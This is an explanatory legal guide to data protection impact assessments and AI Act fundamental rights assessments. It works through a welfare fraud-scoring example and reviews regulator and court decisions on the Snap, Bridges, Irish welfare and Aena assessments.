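**Wrongful investigation.** The model flags 5% of honest recipients, so likelihood is 3. Severity is 4 because someone without savings could fall behind on the rent and lose their home. The Article 29 Working Party mentions financial jeopardy as a consequence that people may not overcome. After the caseworkers' review, investigators visit 88 honest people, or 0.9%, so likelihood falls to 2. Severity also falls to 2 because recipients keep their income while they clear up the mistake, though the visits are still unpleasant.

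**Indirect discrimination** occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Suppose 2,450 of the honest recipients are immigrants and 7,350 are not, and the model wrongly flags 245 people in each group. That is 10% of the immigrants, which gives a likelihood score of 4, but only 3.3% of the others. Severity is 4 because the city stops their payments too.

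After the review, investigators visit 38 of the honest immigrants (1.6%) and 50 of the others (0.7%). Likelihood falls to 3, but an honest immigrant is still more than twice as likely to receive a visit. The city rates severity at 3 instead of 2 because the unequal treatment is an additional harm. People who believe the city suspects them because of their origin may stop applying for benefits they need.

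The 88 visits therefore produce a medium risk for recipients as a whole and a high risk for immigrants.

**Data linkage beyond purpose.** The plan lets the tax and housing departments search the linked file for their own cases. They would routinely check every recipient, so likelihood is 4. Severity is 3 because someone could lose a tenancy because of information they gave when applying for a benefit. The access limits reduce likelihood only to 2, because an investigator could still pass on a finding by telephone. Severity stays at 3 because such a disclosure would have the same consequences.

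For unauthorised access, the city's security staff estimate the chance of a successful break-in at about 1 in 200 a year, which scores 2 for likelihood. Severity scores 4 because the data include hidden addresses. Leaving these out removes the worst scenario, although a leak of information about debts and disabilities would still be serious. Keeping the linked file for two days a month instead of all the time cuts the exposure period by more than 90%, so the city lowers the likelihood score to 1. The original files remain on other systems, so the city has to assess them separately.

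The figures in the first two rows come from counting cases, while those in the last two rely on judgment. The register should show this difference, because in a table a guess by the security staff can look as reliable as a test on thousands of files.

### Advice and the views of people affected

The template puts the data protection officer's advice and the views of affected people near the end, but the city should ask for both before it settles the ratings. Officials may assume that recipients can manage two months without a payment. Recipients might explain that they would miss rent after two weeks, which could raise the severity rating from 3 to 4.

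The Article 29 Working Party accepts various ways of seeking people's views, such as a study, a survey or a question to staff representatives, but asking people to consent to the processing does not count. The city could invite a panel of recipients and a welfare-rights organisation to discuss the kinds of data it links, the letters it sends and what happens after a mistake. If it goes ahead against their views, it should record why.

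Acceptable reasons for not consulting anyone include protecting confidential business plans and avoiding disproportionate effort, but a city that already writes to its recipients every month would struggle to argue that it could not reach them.

CEDPO wants the template to include a field where controllers explain why they rejected the data protection officer's advice. It also warns against leaving the officer to produce the whole DPIA, which needs people who understand the law, the technology and the daily work. The Working Party recommends consulting independent experts where appropriate, including lawyers, security specialists, sociologists and ethicists. For the fraud score, an experienced caseworker may be just as valuable, because they know which records are often wrong.

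### The decision and prior consultation

At the end of the template, the controller decides whether to abandon the processing, consult the data protection authority, proceed as planned, or proceed once certain conditions are met. A responsible official has to approve the finished DPIA.

In the city's register, the rating of 9 for indirect discrimination triggers prior consultation if the city wants to go ahead with the system as it stands. Alternatively, the city could remove frequent moves as an input to the model and test it again. If the error rate for immigrants fell below 1% and the gap between the groups disappeared, the rating could drop to 2 × 2 = 4, and the city could approve the project on condition that it checks the gap again before the first live round. It could also abandon the model's score and use the income comparison instead.

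Consultation cannot make discrimination lawful. If the difference between the groups has no objective justification, the city must remove it or stop the processing. Consultation makes more sense when the city believes it can justify the processing but cannot further reduce a serious remaining risk.

Under Article 36(5), national law can require controllers to consult the supervisory authority or obtain its prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection, even when residual risks are low. A welfare department should therefore check its national law before it chooses "proceed".

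Article 36(3) lists what the controller must send the supervisory authority: the responsibilities of the controllers and processors, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, the data protection officer's contact details, the DPIA itself, and anything else the authority requests. In its guidance *Prior Consultation*, the Irish authority (DPC) also reserves the right to ask for further information. The city should include its test results and explain why it could not close the gap between the groups.

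If the authority receives the request on 1 March 2027, its eight weeks end on 26 April. In complex cases it can extend the deadline by six weeks, to 7 June, but it must tell the city within a month of receiving the request and give reasons. Either deadline can be later if the authority suspends the review period. The city has to plan for these delays, since a contract committing it to an April launch would put pressure on everyone to approve the system.

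Under Article 36(2), the supervisory authority can object, in particular, if the controller has not sufficiently identified or reduced the risk. It then gives written advice and can also use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing. It does not have to reply if it has no objection, but its silence is not approval, and Recital 94 allows it to intervene later.

On paper, the city could avoid consultation by defining high risk as a score of 10 or more, but its scale does not bind the authority. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in a DPIA and still received a fine under Article 35 (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*).

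### Objections to risk scores

Risk scores can look more precise than they are. If investigators visited 98 honest people instead of 88, the rate would reach 1% and likelihood would rise from 2 to 3. Those ten extra visits would raise the score for wrongful investigation by half, from 4 to 6. The levels are also only a ranking, and nobody has shown that a severity of 4 is twice as bad as a 2, so it is unclear what multiplying severity by likelihood measures.

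Different people will also choose different numbers. A welfare-rights group might rate the severity of an unjustified home visit at 3, where the city chose 2. If the likelihood were also 3, the risk would be 9 and the city would have to reconsider the project.

These are good reasons not to rely on the score alone, but they don't justify dropping it. To rate the risks, the city has to state its assumptions, which others can then challenge. The EDPB's template has a column in which the controller discusses whether each risk is acceptable, and the explainer permits simple labels such as low, medium and high. The city should report the number of people affected next to each score. It should also raise the uncertain ratings by one level to see whether the decision would change.

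Another objection is that one number cannot represent harm to several rights. The city's four residual scores average 5.5, which would make the project medium risk even though the risk of discrimination is high. Good security for everyone's data does not make up for the harm to an immigrant whom the city investigates unfairly.

This objection rules out a single total, but the EDPB's template does not require one. Controllers rate each risk in its own row. The Catalan data protection authority goes further with a tool that rates each affected right separately on four levels (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Another Catalan form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, has separate tables for the gravity of a harm and the effort needed to reverse it. These would help the city distinguish a late payment, which it can refund, from an eviction, which it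 may be unable to undo. Separate ratings still don't show how to weigh one right against another, so the city has to justify that weighing in the proportionality assessment.

CEDPO supports a common template but worries that organisations will treat it as a compulsory form. It wants the EDPB to distinguish core fields from those needed only for complex or high-risk processing. For example, it thinks a short description of each processor's role is often enough, without repeating the contract. It would limit the action plan to the measure, the person responsible, the deadline and the effect on the remaining risk.

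The EDPB defends some of the repetition because it lets readers trace each mandatory element. The Working Party considers DPIAs scalable, so a small controller can do one that suits its processing. CEDPO's proposal would make the template easier to use without weakening the legal duty, as long as "core" includes the risks to people. A small town could describe its suppliers in a few lines but would still need the fraud model's error rates, because a wrongly stopped payment does the same damage there as in a large city.

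## Using the supplier's documents and the AI Act's assessment

Most organisations buy their AI, so only the supplier knows some of the facts that a DPIA needs. If the city asks how its fraud model works, the supplier may send a finished DPIA. The city can take facts from it but still has to do its own assessment, because the supplier does not know how many of the city's recipients commit fraud or what happens to people with high scores.

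### What a supplier's assessment can show

The Article 29 Working Party considers it useful to assess a product that different controllers will use for different operations. It gives the example of smart meters. The manufacturer can describe how a meter measures, encrypts and sends data. An electricity company that installs the meters must assess its own plans, such as whether it needs hourly readings, which can show when a household is away, or only a monthly reading for the bill.

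The city should first check which processing the supplier's document covers. The supplier may have assessed how it trained the model, how it secures its servers or how a typical customer uses the product. Even a thorough DPIA of the training may not cover home visits.

A supplier's test results are easy to misread because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is among the people tested. Suppose the supplier states that 93% of its model's flags are correct. It tested the model on old files from 500 fraud cases and 500 honest people, and the model flagged 350 of the fraud cases and 25 of the honest people. At the same error rates, only 22% of its flags would be correct in the city, where 2% of recipients commit fraud. The city should ask for both error rates and calculate the result for its own population.

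### The processor's duty to help

If the supplier handles the city's files as a processor, Article 28(3)(f) requires the contract to oblige the supplier to help the city with security, data breaches, DPIAs and prior consultation. How much help it must give depends on the nature of the processing and the information it has. The supplier should therefore be able to explain who can open the files and when it deletes them, but it may not know how another company trained the language model inside its product. In that case, the city has to get the information elsewhere or treat the gap as a risk.

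Article 28(3)(f) does not require the supplier to write the DPIA, and it does not settle who pays for the help. It also gives the city no rights against a supplier that only sells it a program. In that case, the city depends on the purchase contract. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, so its tender should ask for:

- both error rates, the number of cases behind them and the origin of the test files;
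- the sources of the training data, and any finding against the developer by a court or an authority;
- the names of subcontractors, including the developer of any language model in the product;
- advance notice of each new version, with its test results.

A supplier may refuse to share some of this information to protect trade secrets. The city can usually do without the source code, but it cannot assess the risk of wrongful investigations without the model's error rates. If the supplier withholds them, the city has to test the model itself or choose another product.

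### Whether the developer trained the model lawfully

A buyer can also inherit a problem from the model's development. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) considered what happens when a developer has processed personal data unlawfully to build a model. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* summarises the three situations it covers:

- The developer uses the model itself, and the model still contains personal data. The earlier breach may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the purposes.
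- Another organisation deploys a model that still contains personal data. That organisation should carry out an "appropriate assessment" of how the developer built it.
- The developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to the further use of the model itself.

Most buyers are in the second situation unless the model is anonymous. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models* says they should check where the personal data came from and whether anyone has found an infringement in the development phase. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed* (2024) adds that the depth of the check can vary with the risks the deployment creates for the people whose data went into the model. A public chatbot that might repeat someone's medical history calls for more checking than an internal tool that outputs only a number.

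A developer who calls a model anonymous has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. That chance depends partly on the technique. A logistic regression with 12 weights, trained on 100,000 files, reveals almost nothing about any one person. A nearest-neighbour model compares each new case with stored old ones, so it may contain the files themselves. Even if the model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to the city's own files when the model scores them.

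The EDPB bases this check on the general duty of accountability rather than Article 35, so a buyer may have to do it even when no DPIA is required. The city can conveniently record the check in a DPIA, and should finish the check before signing a contract. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that an authority that finds a developer broke the law can temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase data or retrain the model. The city could then lose its fraud model halfway through the year, or receive a replacement that makes different errors.

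The opinion gives deployers no checklist. For a fraud model, the city could ask which other cities supplied the case files and what legal basis they had for sharing them. For a tool built on a language model, such as the retailer's CV-screening software, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest better questions. This draft, adopted for consultation on 7 July 2026, addresses private organisations that collect training data from the web or hire others to do it. The EDPB recommends that they define precise collection criteria, filter out certain kinds of data, avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping, and record when they collected the data.

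The retailer could ask which of these measures the developer took. If the supplier replies only that the data were public, it has not shown that the training was lawful, because the GDPR also protects personal data that anyone can read online.

### The provider's information under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Under Article 26(9), deployers must use this information when they carry out a DPIA. The articles are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act.

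The city's fraud score is probably a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(a) includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to decide whether to reduce or reclaim them. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but never those that profile people, so the exemption probably doesn't cover the score even if it only prepares an investigation.

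Article 26(9) makes the provider's instructions a source for the DPIA, but they do not replace it. The deployer can also draw on the provider's declaration of conformity, but this does not replace the DPIA either. In it, the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements and, if the system processes personal data, complies with the GDPR. According to Fox Rothschild, the EDPB expects data protection authorities to take the declaration into account, but a deployer cannot rely on it blindly.

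An amendment to the AI Act in July 2026 also makes it easier for the city to check the supplier's claims about bias. Article 4a, inserted by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), permits but does not require deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The city must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It also may not share them with anyone else, so it could not send its supplier recipients' ethnic origins and ask it to run the test.

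### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, if they deploy a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* contains the amended text of the article.

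The city would therefore have to carry out a FRIA for its fraud score, and a bank would have to carry out one for its credit score. The retailer would not, even though recruitment is a high-risk use, because it is a private company that provides no public service. It still needs a DPIA and will have to use the provider's information for it. A fixed rule written by people, such as one that sends a letter to everyone whose declared income is off by more than €100, is probably not AI under the Act. It could need a DPIA but would not need a FRIA.

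A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the AI system, how long and how often it will do so, and which groups of people the use is likely to affect. It then identifies the specific risks of harm to those groups, describes the human oversight, and sets out what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

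The two assessments overlap most on risk, because a DPIA also has to consider harms such as discrimination. They differ on the following points.

| Subject | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Must show that it is necessary and proportionate | No separate test |
| People considered | At least those whose data the controller processes | Everyone the system is likely to affect, even if it has no data on them |
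| Time | No fixed field | Period and frequency of use |
| If harm occurs | Measures against the risks, with no express duty to plan for complaints | Internal governance and complaint arrangements |
| Advice | Data protection officer and, where appropriate, the people affected | No express duty to consult |
| Authority | Consultation before launch if high risk remains | Notice of the results, whatever the level of risk |

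The second row could matter in a neighbourhood that the model flags often. Employers or landlords may start to distrust everyone who lives there, including residents who have never claimed a benefit and on whom the city holds no file. A DPIA that covered only welfare recipients would miss this effect.

The July amendment also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. The original Article 27(4), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, provided that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. The new wording lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This saves the city from describing its system twice, but it doesn't shorten the DPIA and only helps if the city has a good one.

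### Relying on someone else's rights assessment

Article 27(2) of the AI Act lets a deployer rely "in similar cases" on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. This looks less strict than both the GDPR's test, which requires similar risks as well as similar operations, and the Article 29 Working Party's "very similar" standard for reusing a finished DPIA.

The AI Act does not define a similar case. The better reading takes account of what a FRIA must contain, including the deployer's own process and the people affected "in the specific context". A deployer could instead argue that two cities are similar if they use the same model for the same purpose. On the better reading, a city that suspends payments as soon as the model flags someone is not in a similar case to one that sends a letter, and no provider could assess either city's complaint procedure on the city's behalf.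 This makes the AI Act's test close to the GDPR's in practice, though a city could take the technical parts of its assessment straight from the provider.

Whichever reading prevails, it cannot relax the GDPR's requirements, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions that do not concern DPIAs. A city that lawfully relied on its provider's assessment for the FRIA would still breach Article 35 of the GDPR if it had no DPIA. Article 27 of the AI Act does not make clear whether a deployer that relies on someone else's assessment must notify the authority. The safer course is to submit a completed form and name the source of the assessment.

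### Dates, templates and joint guidelines

The July amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 27 covers only Annex III, so the FRIA duty applies from the 2027 date, as do Article 26(9) and the duty to provide instructions under Article 13. Until then, a buyer has to get this information through its contract.

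The amendment does not postpone the DPIA duty. If the city wants to start scoring in March 2027, it needs to finish the DPIA by then, even though no FRIA is due.

Deployers of older systems may have more time to complete the FRIA. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, what counts is when the provider first put that type and model on the market. A city that buys an unchanged 2026 model in 2028 could therefore argue that it has until 2030. A bank with an equally old credit-scoring system has no 2030 deadline and might never owe a FRIA for it. The GDPR has no similar exemption from the DPIA for either of them.

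The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, has drafted a FRIA template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced the template on 16 November 2026, together with a draft explanatory notice. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to test the template. The final version will be compulsory, unlike the EDPB's template for DPIAs.

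Deployers that want to start earlier can use unofficial guides. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is mainly for public bodies. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded research projects and carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. Neither guide can replace the compulsory form once it exists.

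The EDPB and the Commission are also writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In a January 2026 opinion on the amendment, the EDPB and EDPS expected the guidelines later that year. In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a draft would follow within months. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the draft was still expected soon. There was no sign of a published draft in early December.

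The city can keep both assessments in one file. The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* starts with a shared description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by separate checks on whether each assessment is necessary. Using it, the city could complete the DPIA before its launch in 2027 and add the FRIA when the AI Act requires it.

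## How regulators and courts judge a finished assessment

Outsiders rarely read a DPIA before a system starts, because the controller has to submit it only if high risk remains. A regulator or court usually sees it after a complaint or during an inquiry. The main British, Irish and Spanish decisions from 2020 to 2026 mostly concern organisations that had written a DPIA but were faulted for its date or contents.

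### No assessment, or one written too late

A missing DPIA is the easiest failure to prove. The British government conceded before any judgment that it had launched NHS Test and Trace without one. If a DPIA exists, the dispute is often about whether it was completed before the processing began.

Ireland's Department of Social Protection began using facial matching in 2013 on people registering for a Public Services Card, which they need for many welfare payments. Software converts each photograph into a template of the face and compares it with those of people who registered earlier. According to the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of the Department of Social Protection* (2025), the department held photographs and templates of 3,488,101 people by September 2021. It wrote its first DPIA in February 2020, for a software upgrade that went live in January 2021.

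The department argued that it did not need a DPIA in May 2018 because the risks had not changed since 2013. The Data Protection Commission made no finding on whether one was required then, so its decision does not settle whether an old system with unchanged risks needs a DPIA. It did hold that the upgrade required one, given the scale of the processing, the biometric data and the number of elderly, pregnant and disabled people who depended on the benefits.

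An assessment written before the DPIA duty took effect can sometimes satisfy it. South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scan the faces in a crowd, software compares them with a watchlist, and an officer checks each possible match before anyone acts on it. The British DPIA duty for law enforcement, section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, took effect on 25 May 2018. Edward Bridges, whose face the police conceded they had scanned twice, complained, among other things, that they had no DPIA on that date. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the Divisional Court dismissed this point. The police had a privacy impact assessment dated February 2018 that covered the system, and they later revised it and renamed it a DPIA.

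A DPIA can also be ready before launch and still come too late to influence the design. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a chatbot in January 2023 and launched "My AI", built on OpenAI's language model, on 27 February. It dated its first DPIA three days before the launch, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). Snap produced three more versions by the end of May. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that all four breached Article 35. Snap produced a fifth version on 22 November, almost nine months after launch, which the ICO accepted without issuing an enforcement notice.

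A reviewer would detect this failure by comparing the date of each version with the dates of the contract, the pilot and the launch. Snap's second version came six days before the chatbot reached all British users. The third is dated the day the ICO formally demanded the documents, and the fourth is dated the day Snap first responded to that demand. A regulator could reasonably suspect that the inquiry, more than the product, determined when Snap updated its DPIA.

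### A description too general for the actual use

The police in the Bridges case explained well in their DPIA how the technology worked. They acknowledged that the public might find facial recognition intrusive and wrote that they intended to process as many faces as possible at each event. They concluded that the system would comply with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights if officers used it as described.

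The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It found that officers had too much discretion over where to set up the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, which could include "persons where intelligence is required". Because the police had not dealt with the risks of that discretion, their DPIA failed to assess the risks to people and set out measures against them, as section 64 requires. The court declared the DPIA unlawful as part of a wider ruling against the police's use of the system.

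The Dutch court had a similar concern about SyRI, where the State relied on a single assessment of a law to cover five projects. In both cases, the choices that determined who would be affected were made after the assessment or outside it.

The ICO provisionally found that Snap's early DPIAs did not adequately explain how it used people's questions for advertising, which kinds of data it used for this, or how long it kept the data. Snap had compared the chatbot with a search engine without considering whether people might tell a chatbot more. Its example was a user looking for the best Mexican food in town, but teenagers might ask more sensitive questions of a product that Snap described internally as an "AI best friend".

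In the fifth version, Snap traced the data step by step between itself, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It described text and image questions separately and gave a retention period for each kind of data, such as 180 days for technical data about a question. It also replaced a general reference to users with daily and monthly user numbers.

An overly general DPIA often describes the software in detail but gives little detail about anything else. If the welfare department describes its scoring model in ten pages and then writes only that investigators will "take appropriate action", the reader cannot tell whether a high score leads to a letter or a stopped payment.

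### Necessity asserted without evidence

The Irish department argued that its DPIA's summary of the laws it relied on, together with the rest of the document, covered necessity and proportionality. The Data Protection Commission found no details of why facial matching was necessary or proportionate, and held that the department had breached Article 35(7)(b). Even if a law permits facial matching, citing it does not show that the department needs to use facial matching on millions of people.

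The department had figures it could have started from. It reported in a 2017 public guide that the software had detected about 165 cases of suspected identity fraud, and it ran the matching process 992,076 times between January 2018 and September 2021. A proper assessment could have examined how many of the suspected frauds turned out to be real, how much money they involved, and how many would have been caught by checking identity documents.

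The police in the Bridges case had evidence of this kind, at least in court. They showed that the trial had led to arrests or other outcomes in 37 cases where existing methods had failed to find the person. A reviewer can weigh such a figure against the intrusion, though it doesn't prove that a system is proportionate.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, imposed a much larger fine for the same defect on Aena, the Spanish airport operator, which used facial recognition to identify passengers. Aena was fined €10,043,002 for breaching Article 35, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), Spain's official gazette. CMS reports that Aena's DPIA did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate, and describes the fine as the highest in Spain to date. Spanish News Today's *Spanish airport authority fined €10 million for using facial recognition scanners* reports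 that the AEPD insisted Aena had never justified its need for biometric data and that less intrusive methods could have achieved the same goals. The AEPD also suspended the biometric processing until Aena completes a proper DPIA.

The fines on the Irish department and Aena are a poor guide to which DPIA was worse. The department's €40,000 fine for its DPIA also covered a second defect, and Aena's fine was about 250 times as high. Irish law limits a fine on a public body to €1 million in most cases, while Aena's fine exceeded the fixed €10 million limit for Article 35, so it must have depended on the limit based on turnover.

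A reviewer can usually spot this failure in the necessity section, which contains a legal citation or repeats the purpose but has no figures and no comparison with another method.

### Risks to people that the assessment missed

The Irish department identified 12 risks and sorted them by data protection principle. One was that someone might reuse the data without a legal basis, but the department did not consider that it might itself lack a legal basis for collecting the data and using them for facial matching. The Data Protection Commission later found that it had no valid basis, and treated the omission as a breach of Article 35(7)(c), which requires an assessment of risks. The Commission's *Inquiry concerning the Department of Social Protection* found no evidence of inadequate security.

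This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2019 Bridges judgment, in which the Divisional Court remarked that a DPIA need not identify legal risks. Controllers subject to Article 35 are safer following the Irish view. A government that holds people's facial data without a legal basis deprives them of a protection the GDPR gives them, even if the data never leaks.

The main gap in Snap's early DPIAs was their treatment of risks to children. Children aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily British users in its first seven weeks. Snap recorded that every risk would be "compounded" for them, but its first two DPIAs contained no measures specifically for children. The ICO also provisionally found that Snap had not assessed advertising aimed at teenagers, the large-scale processing of sensitive data, or whether young users would understand what happened to their data.

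At first, Snap rated its risks in single words, such as "probable", "significant" and "high", and gave no reasons. In the fifth version of its assessment, it explained each rating for seven general risks, listed other safeguards it had considered and said why it had rejected them. It then assessed the risks to teenagers separately against the 15 principles of the ICO's code on children's data.

Single-word ratings also hid a serious mistake. In all four early versions, Snap recorded that a "high" risk to teenagers would remain after its safeguards and that it accepted this risk. If that rating was correct, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. Snap replied that its staff had judged the risk to be medium and someone had entered the wrong word, which a senior executive confirmed in a signed witness statement. The ICO noted some inconsistency in Snap's account but accepted it, and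 so found no breach of the duty to consult. If Snap's account is right, its team missed the error for three months.

A small pilot can involve a severe risk too. The British Home Office fitted GPS ankle tags to up to 600 migrants on immigration bail, to test whether tracking helped it stay in contact with them and could replace detention. On 1 March 2024 the ICO (2024) announced an enforcement notice and a warning. It found that the Home Office had not sufficiently assessed how intrusive continuous location tracking is. The Home Office had also failed to assess the effect on people whose immigration status may already make them vulnerable, according to EIN, a British website on immigration law. The Home Office rejected the ICO's finding that it had failed to address the privacy risks, according to *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds* (Trendall,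 2024).

A DPIA doesn't show which risks it missed, so a reviewer has to compare its list of risks with the people it describes elsewhere. If a third of the users are children, or all of the data subjects are asylum seekers, the risk table should include harms specific to those groups.

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Snap's first three DPIAs relied on a notice that appeared when someone first opened the chatbot and told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. By the fourth version, Snap had removed this instruction from the notice without giving a reason, although the ICO had evidence that people were sharing sensitive information. The DPIA referred instead to a support page, so users who never visited that page would not have seen the warning.

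Snap also wrote that its policies on data minimisation and purpose limitation "virtually eliminated" the risk that someone would track conversations. It did not describe the policies or explain how they had this effect, so even a reader with full access to the product could not have checked the claim.

The Irish DPIA has a subtler problem, which is that it treats proposed actions as if they had already reduced the risks. The department wrote that all 12 risks "have been mitigated" by 20 "proposed" actions, but elsewhere it wrote that the risks "are being mitigated" and that it was dedicated to completing the actions. The Data Protection Commission did not object to this part, because the department had analysed its measures in detail, but the wording had consequences. In an answer to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023), the government relied on the DPIA's conclusion that no high risk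 remained, under which the department had no duty to consult the regulator.

A reviewer can check whether the safeguards described in an assessment are in place. For My AI, this would have meant opening the app and reading the notice. For the city's fraud score, it could mean asking for last month's list of flagged files and counting how many the caseworkers rejected.

### Whether reviewers judge the conclusions or only the effort

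The Divisional Court gave the fullest account of how judges and the ICO should review a DPIA. A court decides for itself whether the controller has met the duty, so a reasonable attempt is not enough, but it does not redo the assessment. A DPIA fails if the controller approached the task on a basis that is "demonstrably false" or in a way that is "clearly lacking". If the controller has made a conscientious assessment, "any attempt by a court to second-guess that assessment will overstep the mark". The judges took this approach from cases on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider discrimination before they act.

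Under this test, a court would probably not interfere if the city rated the severity of a home visit at 2 and the judge would have chosen 3. It would interfere if the city had assumed that its model wrongly flags 1% of honest recipients when the city's own testing had found 5%.

The Divisional Court upheld the police DPIA, but the Court of Appeal reversed that result a year later. The appeal judges did not reject the test, but they did not ask whether the police had been conscientious. They had already found that the use of facial recognition breached Article 8, and they wrote that the defects in the DPIA were the "inevitable consequence", "notwithstanding the attempt of the DPIA to grapple with the Article 8 issues". The court's formal order likewise declares the DPIA non-compliant as a consequence of the Article 8 breach.

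This approach is strict because a controller can fail the DPIA duty through a legal mistake that experienced judges also made. The police had concluded that their system was lawful, and the Divisional Court had agreed. In the court's favour, a DPIA is supposed to address the risks that actually exist, and police who had looked harder at the watchlists might have written tighter rules for them. However, if every legal defect in a system makes its DPIA defective, a finding against the DPIA adds little to the finding against the system.

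The appeal was also narrower than many summaries of the case suggest. The ICO took part and criticised the police for ignoring possible racial and gender bias and the consequences of false matches. The court did not rule on those criticisms because they fell outside the ground of appeal on the DPIA. It considered bias separately, under the equality duty, which it found the police had breached. Bridges is therefore not authority that every DPIA must test for bias, though a controller that uses facial recognition or fraud scores would be unwise to omit such a test.

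In the Snap case, the ICO cited the Divisional Court's test and applied it generously. Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be more tentative with a chatbot than with a search engine. The ICO did not decide whether this was reasonable, even though it knew that users were sharing sensitive information, or whether Snap's legal bases and retention periods were lawful. The ICO found it sufficient that Snap had considered these questions and documented its reasoning. This approach gives companies a good reason to think carefully, but it also lets a well-argued DPIA pass even if its conclusion is doubtful.

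The Spanish authority examined the substance more closely and concluded that Aena could have used less intrusive methods. In the Irish decision, which falls between the two, the Data Protection Commission criticised the department for not explaining why the processing was necessary and not analysing its legal basis in detail. A careful but mistaken analysis might have satisfied Article 35, but the facial matching would still have been unlawful under other articles.

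The strongest position is that reviewers should check facts and law independently but give controllers some discretion over ratings such as severity. It is less clear how closely they should review necessity, because Article 35(7)(b) requires only "an assessment" of it. Section 64, the provision in Bridges, does not list necessity at all, so the judges there did not have to address the question. But a regulator that thinks a system is unnecessary does not have to rely on Article 35, because other provisions of the GDPR require the processing to be necessary in fact, however carefully the controller argued that it was.

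Courts may rule on these questions in both European cases. The Irish department appealed on 7 July 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *Department of Social Protection to fight GDPR ruling in court*. Aena (2025) announced that it would also go to court, arguing that the fine was disproportionate and punished the alleged breach of a "formal obligation".

### Whether a missing assessment makes the processing unlawful

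A controller that skips a required DPIA breaches Article 35. It is less clear whether the breach also makes the processing unlawful. If it does, people could have a right to have their data erased.

The closest ruling from the Court of Justice is case C-60/22, decided in May 2023. A German court asked what follows if a public authority lacks the joint controller arrangement required by Article 26 or the record of processing required by Article 30. The Court held that such a breach does not in itself make the processing unlawful in a way that gives people a right to erasure or restriction. Lawfulness depends mainly on whether the controller has a legal basis under Article 6. The Court pointed to other remedies, such as compensation and orders from the data protection authority.

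Article 35 is in the same chapter of the GDPR as those two duties, so the same reasoning probably applies to a missing DPIA. The maximum fine for breaching Article 35 is also lower than the maximum for processing without a legal basis, which suggests that the legislature saw the two breaches as separate and the first as usually less serious.

The opposite view can also be defended. A record of processing describes what an organisation does, whereas a DPIA is meant to stop or change a harmful project before it begins. Article 35 requires the assessment "prior to the processing", which reads more like a condition than a filing duty. The Court also limited its ruling to breaches that do not in themselves infringe the principle of accountability, which requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. A claimant could argue that a controller with no DPIA for a high-risk system cannot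 show its compliance.

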